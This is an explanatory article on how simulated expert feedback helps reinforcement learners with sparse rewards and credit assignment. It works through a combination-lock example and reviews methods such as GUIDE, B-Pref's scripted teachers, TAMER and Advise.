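# Simulated expert feedback as a remedy for sparse rewards and credit assignment in reinforcement learning

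## Why rare rewards make learning slow

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns a task by trial and error. Each time the program acts, its surroundings change and it receives a reward, a number that scores the result. Over many attempts, it shifts towards the actions that brought more reward. Engineers have used the method to play board and video games, steer robots and train language models to solve mathematical problems. Learning this way takes a great many attempts, and far more when rewards are rare. A chess program may get a reward only at the end of the game, and a robot that assembles engines may get one only when the engine runs.

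One remedy is for an expert to give the learner feedback during the task. The expert is often simulated, meaning that a program judges the learner's behaviour in place of a person. How much this feedback helps depends on whether the learner never reaches the reward, or reaches it but cannot tell which of its actions led to it.

### The basic quantities, worked on a lock

Suppose a lock opens after ten correct presses in a row, each on one of four buttons. The learner must make all ten presses before seeing whether the bolt moves. One full attempt is called an episode.

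The state sₜ is the situation at step t, here the buttons pressed so far. The action aₜ is the next press. The policy π(a | s) is the probability that the learner chooses action a in state s. For an untrained learner, it is 1/4 for every button. The reward rₜ is 0 for the first nine presses, then 1 if the lock opens and 0 otherwise. A single reward given at the end of an episode is called an outcome reward.

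The return adds up the rewards from step t onwards:

Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, shrinks later rewards. With γ = 1, the return on the lock is simply 1 or 0. The value of a state is the return the learner can expect from it under its current policy, with E standing for the average over all the ways the episode might go:

V(s) = E[Gₜ | sₜ = s]

For a learner that presses at random, the value at the start is 1/4¹⁰, or 1 in 1,048,576. After nine correct presses it is 1/4. The advantage measures how much better an action is than the policy's average action in the same state:

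A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), where Q(s, a) = E[Gₜ | sₜ = s, aₜ = a]

The correct tenth press has an advantage of 1 − 1/4 = 3/4, while the correct first press has an advantage of only 3/1,048,576, or about 0.000003. Both presses are equally necessary to open the lock, but the effect of the first is almost undetectable in a random learner's returns.

### When no reward turns up

A random attempt has a 1 in 1,048,576 chance of opening the lock. A learner that never repeats a combination still needs about 524,000 attempts on average, because each failure rules out only one combination.

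Suppose an expert answers "right" or "wrong" after each press. One "wrong" on the first press rules out 262,144 combinations. If the learner never repeats a wrong button at the same position, it gets at most three "wrong" answers per position, or 30 across all ten. The average is 15, because the correct button is equally likely to be the first, second, third or fourth one tried.

Whitehead (1991) proved a similar gap for a class of idealised tasks in which the learner can reverse every action, only reaching the goal gives a reward, and the mix of helpful and harmful actions is the same everywhere except at the edges of the state space. If a random action leads away from the goal more often than towards it, the expected time to first reach the goal grows exponentially with the depth of the space, meaning the distance from the goal to the farthest state. Even when only 55% of the moves that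 change the distance go the wrong way, the search soon becomes very long as depth increases.

Whitehead then added an external critic, a rule that sends a positive signal for the best action and a negative one for any other. With this critic, the search time grows at most linearly with the number of states. The critic can skip most steps, since halving the share of steps that get feedback only doubles the bound. If the learner can undo a bad move or restart after one, the bound depends only on the length of the solution. These bounds assume a correct critic, and Whitehead warned that a poor one biases the learner in the wrong direction.

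### What makes a reward sparse

A sparse reward is zero, or another constant, at nearly every step and informative only at rare events such as success. In *Zero-Incentive Dynamics*, Molinghen and Lenaerts (2025) measure sparsity by the share of all possible transitions (a state, an action and the state that follows) whose reward exceeds the base level. They also show that this share is a poor guide to difficulty. On a small map with 101 transitions, three of them rewarded, they disabled up to four unrewarded ones. This raised the rewarded share from 3 in 101 to as much as 3 in 97, but random exploration found the exit less often.

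An even simpler example comes from Arumugam, Henderson and Bacon (2021), in *An Information-Theoretic Perspective on Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning*. Add a constant, say 1, to every reward. The lock now pays at every press, the returns are 10 and 11 instead of 0 and 1, and the learner is no better off. (The trick needs episodes of equal length. Where success ends the episode early, a constant bonus pays the learner to dawdle.)

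What the learner lacks is information about its actions, and Arumugam and colleagues measure that directly:

I(A; G | S) = E[ D( p(G | s, a) ‖ p(G | s) ) ]

Here p(G | s) is the distribution of returns from a state, p(G | s, a) is that distribution once the action is known, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. The average is over the states and actions that the policy visits. Unlike the advantage, which compares only the means of the two distributions, the divergence compares the full distributions. A task is information-sparse if the average divergence stays below some small ε for every policy the learner might start from.

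The random learner on the lock gains about two millionths of a bit of information per press. An expert who says whether its first guess among four buttons is right gives it about 0.8 of a bit.

### When the reward cannot be traced

Suppose instead that a lock with four buttons takes fifty presses, but only three of them affect whether it opens. A random attempt opens it about once in 4³ = 64 tries, so the learner gets a reward soon enough. But the learner does not know which three presses mattered, and 19,600 possible sets of three could explain a successful episode. A rule that makes every action in a successful episode more likely will strengthen the 47 presses that had no effect along with the three that did.

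A learner can eventually work out which positions matter by comparing successes. The button at a position that matters is the same in every success, while the buttons at other positions vary. A learner that kept perfect records would usually identify the three positions that matter after about five successes, or some 320 attempts. An expert could point them out after the first success.

Credit assignment is the problem of working out how much each action contributed to a later result. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence research, described it in 1961 with games such as chess in mind. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret et al., 2023) quotes his observation that "each ultimate success is associated with a vast number of internal decisions". Minsky asked how to divide the credit among those decisions. He thought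 equal shares would work only where the decisions hardly depend on one another. For harder problems, he recommended rewarding partial goals and training on problems of increasing difficulty.

*From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment for language models, notes that widely used training methods still give every token (a word or piece of a word) in an attempt the same credit. If one wrong step early on makes an attempt fail, the dozens of correct steps after it each get the same penalty as the wrong one.

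Researchers often treat exploration and credit assignment as one problem, and the two are hard to separate in experiments. Pignatelli and colleagues divide them at the first success, with exploration responsible for finding it and credit assignment for learning from it. They say it is an open question how many successes a credit-assignment method needs before it starts to work.

Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, trained a language model with 1.5 billion parameters to find a path from the centre of a star-shaped graph to a given tip. When the graph had three short branches, the model succeeded about 20% of the time before training. It then learned the task with all four training methods they tried, and needed fewer rounds with the one built for finer credit assignment than with the plain method. When the graph had ten branches of ten nodes,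 the model's success rate started at zero and stayed there with all four methods.

Two of the four failed even though they score individual steps. They score a step by finishing the attempt several times from before it and several times from after it, then comparing the success rates. If every continuation fails, both rates are zero and so is the score. Minsky's second recommendation did work. Mixing graphs with five branches of five nodes into the training set let the model learn the hard graphs from outcome rewards alone. When the easy graphs had only two branches, or branches only two nodes long, the model learned only the easy task. This is one small model on one puzzle, but the difference between 20% and zero is clear.

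### How learners pass reward backwards

The classic tool is temporal-difference learning. After each step the learner compares its old estimate with a slightly better-informed one and corrects the old estimate by a fraction of the difference:

δₜ = rₜ + γQ(sₜ₊₁, aₜ₊₁) − Q(sₜ, aₜ)

On the ten-press lock, the first success changes only the estimate for the tenth press. The next time the learner gets the first nine presses right, the ninth press gains some credit from the tenth, and so on back to the first. If the learner presses at random wherever it has no estimates yet, credit takes about 1.4 million attempts to reach the first press, and three quarters of those are spent reaching the first success. In a fifty-step episode, credit needs at least fifty such updates to reach the first action.

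Learners can spread each correction over many earlier steps at once, usually giving the most to the latest. But how recent a step is gives only a rough indication of whether it caused the reward. Pignatelli and colleagues describe a learner that picks up a key, wanders about for hundreds of steps and then opens a door. The wandering gets most of the credit because it happened closer to the reward than picking up the key did.

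Many current methods add a critic, a second model that predicts values, and make each action more or less likely in proportion to its estimated advantage. But the critic learns from the same returns as the policy. While every return is zero, it correctly predicts zero everywhere, so every estimated advantage is also zero.

Long horizons make learning harder even when exploration is not a problem. In *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2025) built a lock with 256 to 4,096 states and two actions in each, where a wrong action sends the learner back to the start. They supplied data covering every state and action. Performance still fell as the lock grew, and it fell faster for a learner that passed values back one step at a time than for one that passed them back 64 steps. The two learners made similar errors from one update to the next, but the one-step learner's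 estimates were much further from the true values. This gap widened with distance from the goal because each estimate inherits the errors of the one after it. Larger networks and lower learning rates helped little or not at all.

### What an expert could add, and why programs play the part

Expert feedback after each action can help with both sparse rewards and credit assignment. The agent gets this feedback whether or not the attempt succeeds, so it can learn from failed attempts too. Because each judgment concerns one particular action, there is little need to work out which action deserves credit or blame.

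Learning depends on how soon rewards arrive, not only on how many there are. Molinghen and Lenaerts trained a team of agents to cross two laser beams on the way to an exit, with no reward for the crossings. When the researchers added a reward for each agent's first crossing of each beam, the team learned a good policy much faster. They then delayed this reward by one to four steps without changing the number of rewards, and the results got worse as the delay grew.

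Step-by-step scores do not guarantee learning. Prakash and Buvanesh also had stronger models, which solved about 65% and 85% of the hard graphs, score the learner's steps on those graphs. Roughly half or more of the steps received a nonzero score, but the learner still never solved the task, and its answers often decayed into repeated characters. Prakash and Buvanesh suspect that the scoring models, though good at the task, behaved too differently from the learner for their scores to help it.

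People can give such feedback, and *A Survey on Enhancing Reinforcement Learning in Complex Environments* (Rashidi Laleh and Nili Ahmadabadi, 2024) reviews many systems in which they do, mostly to improve sample efficiency, which is how little experience a learner needs to reach a given level of performance. But long training runs require too many verdicts for people to supply. If a learner trains on the fifty-press panel for 100,000 attempts and receives a verdict on every press, it needs five million verdicts. At one every two seconds, a person would need about 2,800 hours to give them. The problem is worse for language-model agents. In one software-repair set-up that Zhang cites, a single attempt averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens, roughly the length of a novel.

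Researchers also simulate experts because the feedback is repeatable. People tire, and two people judging the same action may disagree. To test how a learning method copes with an unreliable expert, a researcher can set a program to err exactly 10% of the time, then run the same simulated expert on a rival method. But a program can judge only by what somebody has built or trained into it, so the simulated expert for the ten-press lock needs to have the combination.

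## What a simulated expert is

The simulated expert for the ten-press lock can be a few lines of code that compare each press with the stored combination. In general, a simulated expert is a program that takes in something the learner has done and returns a judgement of it, in place of a person who knows the task. The feedback f is then a function of the state and the action:

f = H(s, a)

The input may also be a clip of several steps, or two clips to compare. The output may be a score, a verdict, a choice between the clips or the action the learner should have taken. In every case the program needs some knowledge of the task that the learner lacks, and its judgement does not change the task.

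### Environments, recordings and simulated users

A simulated environment computes what happens next. In the lock example, it is the mechanism that moves the bolt. The learner could attempt the task without the expert, but not without this mechanism. The environment also supplies the task's own reward. The learner's goal is to obtain that reward, and the expert's judgement only helps it do so.

A recorded demonstration covers only the states the demonstrator reached. A learner that takes a wrong turn in a maze soon reaches states outside the recording, but it can still query a simulated expert about its next step. *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines an "expert oracle" that returns an expert's values for any state and action the learner queries. In that analysis, how much the oracle helps depends heavily on whether the learner can represent the expert's policy.

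The term "simulated user" has two meanings. *An Evaluation Methodology for Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Simulated Users* (Bignold, Cruz and colleagues, 2021) uses it for a program that advises a learner, which makes it a simulated expert. In work on chat assistants, it usually means a program that plays the customer. It writes the next message in the conversation, so it is part of the environment.

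Some systems also get feedback from a participant in the conversation. *MIMESIS* (2026) trains agents on conversations with simulated users, then turns each user's thoughts and reactions into a coaching note. A copy of the agent reads the note and acts as the judge, rescoring the agent's reply token by token. Training gives more weight to the tokens that the copy rates as more likely than the agent did.

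*StudentSim* (2026) uses a simulated student as the reward model for a chess tutor. Human experts rated this tutor above both one trained with a general language model playing the student and one trained without reinforcement learning. The simulated student supplies the reward, but it isn't a simulated expert because it stands in for a pupil rather than somebody who knows chess.

### Testing a method and training a learner

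Many simulated experts are used only to test methods designed to learn from people. *CueLearner* (2025) presents a method for learning from human feedback, but its experiments needed far more labels than people could supply, so a trained agent gave the feedback in a billiards task and a route planner gave it in a navigation task. People gave feedback only in a final trial with a robot.

Researchers were doing much the same in the 1990s with expert systems, which store a specialist's knowledge as rules. In *Simulated Expert Evaluation of Multiple Classification Ripple Down Rules*, Kang, Preston and Compton studied a method in which a specialist adds a rule each time the system gives a wrong answer. They replaced the specialist with a second set of rules, which a machine-learning algorithm had built from the full set of cases. Whenever the system's answer differed from the simulated expert's,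 the simulated expert supplied the conditions for a new rule.

Kang and colleagues also varied how much the simulated expert knew. The top level used every condition in its own reasoning, the middle level used only one, and the bottom level picked conditions at random. On chess, noughts-and-crosses and medical data, every level except the random one gave error rates close to those of the machine-learned rules. On the medical data, one of the middle-level experts did better than the top one. They took this as a sign of how weak simulated experts are compared with real ones, and expected a person to do better.

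A simulated expert can also supply the training signal for a system that people will later use. *ClinTutor-R1* (2025) trains a tutor for medical students by having a language model score each of the tutor's responses.

A simulated expert used for testing should resemble a person, mistakes included, whereas mistakes in training only do harm. In a test, the right answers are already known. Bignold and colleagues regard their simulated users as tools for testing, because each needs an existing solution, or at least part of one, before it can give advice.

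### Where the knowledge comes from

A scripted teacher uses fixed rules to derive its answers from the true reward or a known solution. The script in *RIME* (Cheng, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) adds up the true reward over each of two clips and picks the clip with the larger total. This works if the reward changes from step to step. With a sparse reward, the two totals are nearly always the same, so the script has no basis for choosing between them. The lock's script needs the combination because the true reward would give no information about the first nine presses.

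A trained policy can also act as the expert, as in the billiards task. One learner must first learn the task without help, so this approach suits tests or transferring a skill to another learner. The policy's feedback also favors the behavior it learned. If two routes to a goal are equally good and the policy happened to learn one, its feedback may steer other learners away from the second.

A general language or vision model can act as the simulated expert without anyone having to solve the task first. In *ClinTutor-R1*, the judging model scores responses against a rubric with three headings and gets separate instructions for each heading. The model's knowledge comes from its general training, so the designers have to check whether it covers the task.

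The remaining source is one person's feedback, which a program can learn to imitate.

### GUIDE, a copy of one person's feedback

In *GUIDE* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2024), a human trainer watches the agent and judges it continuously by hovering a mouse over a window. The pointer's position gives a score between −1 and 1 at every step, whereas earlier systems offered buttons for good, neutral and bad.

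People react late, so the program moves each score back in time, by two seconds in one task and one second in two others. The researchers chose these delays by trying the system on themselves. The program then adds the person's score fₜ to the task's own reward:

rₜ = fₜ + rₜᵉⁿᵛ

The learner now receives informative feedback at every step, and a standard algorithm can train on the sum.

While the person is scoring, a neural network learns to predict the score f from the state and the action by minimising the error ‖f − f̂‖, where f̂ = Ĥ(s, a) is its prediction. One attempt in five is held out of the training data so that training can stop before the network overfits. After ten minutes the person leaves, and the network supplies the scores for another ten.

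Fifty adults with no experience of the tasks trained agents in three games. In Bowling, the agent earns a point for each pin it knocks down. In Find Treasure, it has 15 seconds to search a maze it can only partly see. It loses a point at every step and gains ten for reaching the treasure. Hide-and-Seek has the same rewards, but the target moves away when the agent comes near.

In Bowling, all the methods did about equally well. In the two mazes, Zhang and colleagues report that GUIDE's success rate was up to 30% higher than that of the same algorithm without human feedback, and that GUIDE matched that algorithm in half the training time. They also compared GUIDE with an improved version of Deep TAMER, an older method that ignores the task's reward and picks whichever action it predicts the person will score highest. Averaged over all fifty trainers, GUIDE's success rate was up to 40 points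 higher. After two minutes of feedback, GUIDE's agents were uncovering the maze faster than the unaided algorithm, which caught up later.

Each trainer had taken six short tests of skills such as reaction time and mental rotation, and the fifteen with the best scores produced better agents.

These gains come from the person and the simulator together. As evidence for the simulator alone, Zhang and colleagues relied on plots of its predictions for attempts it had not seen. They also assumed that a person's score depends only on the state and the action, but later work casts doubt on that. In *Pref-GUIDE*, Ji and Chen (2025) re-examined the same fifty people's scores and found that near-identical behaviour had received very different scores at different times. They suspect that trainers reward any exploration at first but later expect the agent to head for the goal. A network trained on both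 scores gets conflicting targets for nearly the same behaviour.

Ji and Chen therefore trained new simulators on comparisons between clips from the same five seconds. These beat GUIDE's simulator in all three games with the fifteen best trainers, but did slightly worse in Find Treasure with all fifty. The best results overall came from letting all fifty people's simulators vote, though the combined vote no longer simulates any one person.

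### Building in human failings

For tests, researchers want a simulated expert to go wrong in the ways that people do. Bignold and colleagues list seven characteristics of human advice and suggest a way to simulate each:

- **Accuracy** is how well the advice fits the situation. The program gives wrong advice with a set probability.
- **Availability** is how often the adviser answers at all. The program answers at each step with a set probability.
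- **Concept drift** means that the adviser and the learner come to pursue different goals. The program changes the weight it gives to each goal over time.
- **Reward bias** is a leaning towards praise or towards criticism. The program draws its feedback from a skewed distribution.
- **Cognitive bias** covers preconceptions, such as advising only on the familiar parts of a task. A partly trained agent makes a suitably biased adviser.
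- **Knowledge level** is how much of the task the adviser understands. The program stays silent in some regions of the state space.
- **Latency** is the delay before advice arrives, which can attach it to the wrong state. The program holds back some of its answers.

They also adopt three design principles from research on spoken dialogue systems. Consistency means the program never does anything the intended user would not do. Completeness means it can do everything the user might do. Variation means it behaves like real users without always copying the average one, so it sometimes does something unusual.

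Bignold and colleagues demonstrated the approach on Mountain Car, a standard test problem in which a car is too weak to drive straight up a hill and has to rock back and forth to gain speed. They built 36 simulated users, one for each combination of accuracy and availability from 0% to 100% in steps of 20 percentage points. A little accurate advice sped up learning a great deal, and further advice added less and less. Performance dropped most sharply when accuracy fell to 40%, where the advice is wrong more often than right.

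Data from human trials can provide realistic values for how accurate a simulated expert is and how often it gives feedback. *Persistent Rule-based Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (Bignold, Cruz and colleagues, 2021) took these values from an earlier human trial on Mountain Car. People who recommended the next action were right 95% of the time and gave advice on 47% of steps. People who judged the last action were right 48% of the time, which is close to chance, and gave feedback on 27% of steps. A simulated expert that judged actions with 90% accuracy would have made any method that relies on such judgments look better than it would with real people.

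Other researchers have used fewer settings. *A Simulation Framework for Knowledge Acquisition Evaluation* (Cao and Compton, 2005) analysed the errors that specialists make when they build expert systems. *Evaluation of Incremental Knowledge Acquisition with Simulated Experts* (Compton and Cao) controls those errors with two numbers, which set how often the simulated expert writes a rule that is too narrow and how often it writes one that is too broad.

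*Complex Model Transformations by Reinforcement Learning with Uncertain Human Guidance* (2025) simulates the expert with a program that has a single setting, its uncertainty. Without advice, the learner collected a total reward of 698. With advice in every state, it collected 9,900 at zero uncertainty and about 1,500 at an uncertainty of 0.8. When the program covered only a fifth of the states, the total at 0.8 was 524, which is lower than with no advice.

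### One pair of clips, six teachers

The most detailed recipe for a fallible scripted teacher comes from Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, a benchmark for methods that learn from comparisons. The teacher sees two clips of the learner's behaviour, each H steps long, and knows the true reward at every step. It works through four stages:

1. If the total reward of the better clip is below a threshold δ_skip, the teacher skips the query.
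2. If the two totals differ by less than δ_equal, it declares a tie.
3. Otherwise it picks a clip at random, with probabilities that depend on the rewards.
4. With probability ε, it reverses its choice.

For clips A and B, the probability at the third stage is

P(A) = exp(β·S_A) / (exp(β·S_A) + exp(β·S_B)), where S = Σₜ γ^(H−t) rₜ

The number β sets how reliably the teacher picks the better clip. At β = 0 it chooses at random, and as β grows without limit it always picks the clip with the higher S. A γ below 1 makes the teacher short-sighted, giving most weight to the end of the clip, because γ here shrinks earlier rewards instead of later ones as it does in the return.

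Suppose a robot is learning to walk. In clip A it starts well and then stumbles, with rewards of 1.0, 0.8, 0.2 and 0. In clip B it recovers from a stumble, with rewards of 0, 0.2, 0.7 and 0.9. The totals are 2.0 for A and 1.8 for B, so A is slightly better. With γ = 0.9, the four steps get weights of 0.729, 0.81, 0.9 and 1. S is then 1.557 for A and 1.692 for B, so B is better.

Lee and colleagues tie both thresholds to the learner's progress. Each is a tenth of what the current policy earns on average over a clip of that length. If the robot now averages 0.6 per step, it earns 2.4 over four steps, and the threshold is 0.24. The benchmark has six teachers, five of them with a single failing each:

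| Teacher | Failing | Answer on this pair |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | none | A |
| Stoc | random choice, β = 1 | A 55% of the time, B 45% |
| Myopic | short-sighted, γ = 0.9 | B |
| Mistake | reverses its choice, ε = 0.1 | A 90% of the time, B 10% |
| Equal | declares ties, δ_equal = 0.24 | tie |
| Skip | skips poor pairs, δ_skip = 0.24 | A |

Earlier in training, when the robot averaged only 0.3 per step, the threshold would have been 0.12 and the Equal teacher would have picked A. A teacher can also combine failings. One with β = 1, γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1 picks A 47% of the time, which is slightly worse than chance on this pair.

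Lee and colleagues tried the six teachers on two walking tasks and two robot-arm tasks. Ties and skipped queries did little harm. On a hard task with a four-legged robot, they even helped more than the answers from Oracle, which always picks a winner however close the clips are. The wrong answers from Stoc and Mistake often hurt learning badly, even though Mistake is wrong only one time in ten.

The Mistake teacher is a crude model of a person. It is as likely to err on a close pair of clips as on a pair where one shows the robot walking and the other shows it lying on the floor, which breaks the principle of consistency. The benchmark also does not test learners that rarely see a reward. All four tasks have dense rewards, because Lee and colleagues wanted to leave out the separate problem of exploration that sparse rewards bring in.

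### Is a distance script an expert?

Suppose a script gives the learner a point for each move toward the goal and subtracts one for each move away. Like H(s, a), the script takes a state and an action and returns a number, but it might be only a hand-written reward.

Researchers use both names for such programs. Zhang and colleagues ran one as a comparison in the two mazes. It rewarded exploration while the target was out of sight and proximity to the target once it was in view, and they described it as "heuristic feedback, in other words, a dense reward". Bignold and colleagues built an equally short simulated user for Mountain Car. It gives positive feedback for any action that pushes the car in the direction it is already moving.

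Calling a script a scripted teacher or a hand-written reward makes no difference to the learner, because two scripts that return the same numbers produce the same learning. But the scripts can differ in the knowledge they contain. Suppose the goal is on the right-hand hill and the car accelerates left while rolling left. The distance script subtracts a point because the car is moving away from the goal. The Mountain Car rule gives positive feedback because the car needs the run-up. That rule contains a solution to the task, so it is a scripted teacher. The distance script contains only the position of the goal, so on this task it is a hand-written reward.

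The same distance script would work as an expert in an empty room, where every step that shortens the distance is a good step. In a maze, it would reward walking into a dead end next to the treasure. A script that measured distance along the shortest open path would avoid this mistake, but someone would first have to supply a map of the maze.

A simulated expert can make mistakes, as real experts do, provided it has access to the right answer. The Mistake teacher meets this standard because its errors are correct answers that it sometimes reverses. The distance script in a maze is not an expert, since it had no access to the right answer in the first place. By the same standard, a language model that does not understand the task is not an expert, however fluent its judgments.

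Zhang and colleagues treated their script as an upper limit on what human feedback could achieve, because specialists had designed it and it had no noise or delay. In Ji and Chen's experiments, however, the vote of fifty simulators beat a script of this kind in both mazes. The script apparently contained less knowledge about searching a maze than fifty untrained people had between them.

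## Feedback as a judgement of a single action

A learner stands at a junction in a maze. The north exit is the shortest way to the treasure, the east exit leads there by a longer route, and the west exit is a dead end. Until now the learner has nearly always gone west. This time it goes east, and the simulated expert answers "good".

The learner's best use of this answer depends on what "good" means. In TAMER, the oldest of three well-known methods, "good" is a score. The learner predicts a score for each exit and takes the one with the highest. In Advise, "good" is evidence that east is the best exit, which is misleading here. In COACH, "good" means that east is better than what the learner usually does, which is true. Researchers designed all three methods for human trainers but have since tested them with simulated ones too.

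The three methods use evaluative feedback, which judges an action the learner has already taken. *Reinforcement Learning with Human Advice* (Najar and Chetouani, 2020) distinguishes it from guidance, which comes before the action, and from corrective feedback, which also gives the action the learner should have taken. *CueLearner* trains a model of the trainer's feedback and uses it to correct the learner's action in several small steps. Each step takes the action further from the ones the trainer judged, so the model becomes less reliable. The remedy is to collect new feedback on the corrected actions or to limit the total change.

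### A score to maximise at once

Knox and Stone introduced TAMER, short for "Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement", in a 2008 paper, *TAMER*. They set out the argument for it in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (2009):

1. A trainer who understands the task considers an action's long-term effects when judging it.
2. The trainer responds soon after the action, so the feedback concerns only the last few steps.
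3. Each score is therefore a direct label on recent behaviour, and a program can learn to predict scores from labelled examples.
4. Because the scores already take the long term into account, the learner only needs to choose the action with the highest predicted score.

In the simplest version, the learner stores one prediction Ĥ(s, a) for each state and action. When it receives a score f, it moves the prediction a fraction α of the way towards that score:

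Ĥ(s, a) ← Ĥ(s, a) + α[f − Ĥ(s, a)]

It then takes the action with the largest Ĥ(s, a). It never adds up future scores, which amounts to using a discount factor of 0.

This rule doesn't use the task's own reward, so it doesn't matter how rare that reward is. Credit assignment only has to cover a window of about a second. But the learner depends entirely on the expert's judgement. If the expert stays silent, the learner makes no update, because silence could mean that the expert has looked away or is satisfied with the policy.

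The learner also explores without any random actions. At the junction, each "bad" lowers the prediction for west until another exit looks better. But once east has earned a "good", the learner will keep going east unless the expert starts calling it "bad". Knox and Stone accept that the learner needs another way to explore if the trainer does not know about some actions or how good they are.

In their tests with human trainers, the agents learned quickly, but their final performance was limited. Nine people trained agents to play Tetris, and by the third game the agents were clearing about 66 lines on average. The four other learning methods compared had cleared at most about five lines by then. Two of those methods eventually cleared hundreds of thousands of lines per game, but only after thousands of games. Most trainers had stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game because they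 didn't think they could improve the agent further.

The trainer's ability to judge the task limits the agent's performance, but a trainer may judge the task better than they can perform it. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2019) describes an experiment in which an agent trained with Deep TAMER, the neural-network version of TAMER, outperformed its human trainers.

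### A noisy label on the right action

Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues (2013) point out in *Policy Shaping* that earlier researchers had to decide by hand, for each task, how much reward to give for the word "right". Their alternative, policy shaping, uses feedback as evidence about which action is right, not as reward. Their method, Advise, assumes that the expert knows the right action but that some labels arrive wrong. Each label is correct with probability C, independently of the others, and refers to the action the learner has just taken.

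Say an action has received p labels of "right" and q labels of "wrong". If the action really is right, the probability of those labels is proportional to C^p (1 − C)^q. If it is wrong, the probability is proportional to (1 − C)^p C^q. If both possibilities were equally likely before any labels arrived, Bayes' rule gives

P(right) = C^p (1 − C)^q / [C^p (1 − C)^q + (1 − C)^p C^q]

Dividing the top and bottom by C^q (1 − C)^q leaves only the surplus of "right" labels, d = p − q:

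P(right) = C^d / (C^d + (1 − C)^d)

With C = 0.8 and d = 2, the probability is 0.64/(0.64 + 0.04), or 0.94. A single "right" label gives 0.8, and a single "wrong" label gives 0.2. If C = 0.5, the labels are random, and the probability stays at 0.5 no matter how many are given.

The formula uses only the difference between the numbers of "right" and "wrong" labels, so two "right" labels and no "wrong" ones give 0.94, and so do twelve "right" and ten "wrong". An expert who is right 80% of the time would rarely contradict themselves as often as in the second case, but the formula doesn't account for this because it takes C as given.

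Even odds are also too generous when there are many actions and only one is right. Advise therefore assumes exactly one right action per state and gives each action a the weight

C^(d of a) × (1 − C)^(sum of d over the other actions)

This is proportional to [C/(1 − C)]^d. At C = 0.8, each surplus "right" multiplies an action's weight by four. If one of four actions has a surplus of two and the others have no labels, the weights are 16, 1, 1 and 1, so the labelled action has a probability of 84%.

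The learner multiplies these probabilities by its own. To calculate its own, it keeps a range of plausible values for each action, draws a value from each range many times, and counts how often each action has the highest value. Suppose the learner's own probabilities are 10% for the labelled action and 50%, 20% and 20% for the others. After multiplying and rescaling, the labelled action has 64% and the learner's original favourite has 20%. As the learner gains experience, its own probabilities become more concentrated on one action and can outweigh a few bad labels.

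Griffith and colleagues tested Advise on two small games with a scripted teacher. In Pac-Man, the player has to eat two pellets on a 5 × 5 grid while avoiding a ghost. In Frogger, a frog crosses a 4 × 4 grid with two cars and two water hazards. Winning adds 500 points, losing subtracts 500 and every step subtracts 1. A person had marked the best action in every state beforehand.

Some states had several equally good actions, which breaks the assumption that each state has one right action. The researchers subtracted 10 points from the task's reward for the extra actions, so that the teacher's answer was the only right one. This made the tests easier for Advise than an ordinary game, where an expert with one favourite route would call equally good routes wrong.

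They compared Advise with three methods that turn each label into a number. One adds the number to the task's reward. The other two, action biasing and control sharing, came from Knox and Stone, whose *Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning* (2010) began testing eight ways of combining feedback with reward. Action biasing adds the number to an action's estimated value only when the learner is choosing what to do. Control sharing sometimes lets the feedback alone determine the action.

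The scores below cover the first 300 episodes. Each score is the gain in reward over the same learner without feedback, as a share of the maximum possible reward, so a negative score means that feedback did harm. The teacher labels every action correctly in the ideal case, and labels half of the actions with 80% accuracy in the moderate case.

| Method | Pac-Man, ideal | Frogger, ideal | Pac-Man, moderate | Frogger, moderate |
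|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advise | 0.77 | 0.45 | 0.13 | 0.22 |
| Action biasing | 0.58 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| Control sharing | 0.34 | 0.07 | −0.18 | 0.01 |
| Feedback as reward | 0.54 | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.05 |

Advise clearly performed best with perfect feedback. With moderate feedback, it performed best in Frogger but did worse than action biasing in Pac-Man. Griffith and colleagues think action biasing gave the labels too much influence, but that the extra push towards the goal helped in this case. They also tested rarer labels and less reliable labels, but the paper's table and text are inconsistent about which results belong to which condition.

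The methods that use numbers also need retuning when the task changes. On a 6 × 6 Frogger grid with four cars, the researchers kept all settings the same and took the labels from a trained policy. The feedback still helped Advise but made almost no difference to the other three. Those three have settings that control how quickly the influence of feedback grows and fades, and these need to change because a larger game takes longer to learn. Advise has only one setting, C, which describes the expert and doesn't depend on the size of the game.

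Feedback to language models has been interpreted in a similar way. In on-policy distillation, the learner writes an answer and a teacher model scores each token by how likely the teacher would have been to write it. *An RL View of OPD* (2026) treats the logarithm of that probability as noisy evidence about an ideal policy, and assumes that the evidence is right on average, though it can be wrong for any one token. This replaces Advise's "right" or "wrong" with a graded score. The assumption would fail if the teacher's errors were all biased in the same direction.

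### Learning how reliable an expert is

Advise needs a value for C before training starts. When Griffith and colleagues set C to 0.55 for a teacher who was right 80% of the time, the learner did little better than with no feedback. Setting it to 1 sped up learning in both games, but the researchers warn that overestimating C can lead to a poor policy, especially when feedback is rare.

Yamagata, McConville and Santos-Rodríguez (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning with Feedback from Multiple Humans with Diverse Skills*, estimate C during training. Let P be the learner's current probability that an action is right, based on its own experience and the labels so far. With p "right" labels and q "wrong" ones, the new estimate is

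C = [P·p + (1 − P)·q] / (p + q)

If the learner is 90% sure of an action that has three "right" labels and one "wrong", its estimate of C is (2.7 + 0.1)/4 = 0.7. The learner then recalculates P with the new C and repeats the two steps. It averages the results over the states and actions it visits to get one reliability for each expert. To combine several experts, it multiplies their probabilities.

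In a 5 × 5 Pac-Man game, Yamagata and colleagues simulated eight trainers who each labelled a fifth of the actions, with accuracies ranging from 20% to 90%. The estimates of C all converged to the true values, and the learner did better than with C fixed at 0.8 for every trainer. In separate runs with one trainer each, a trainer who was right 20% of the time was about as useful as one who was right 80% of the time, because the learner could reverse the labels once it estimated that the trainer was usually wrong. With C fixed at 0.8, it followed those labels instead and did much worse.

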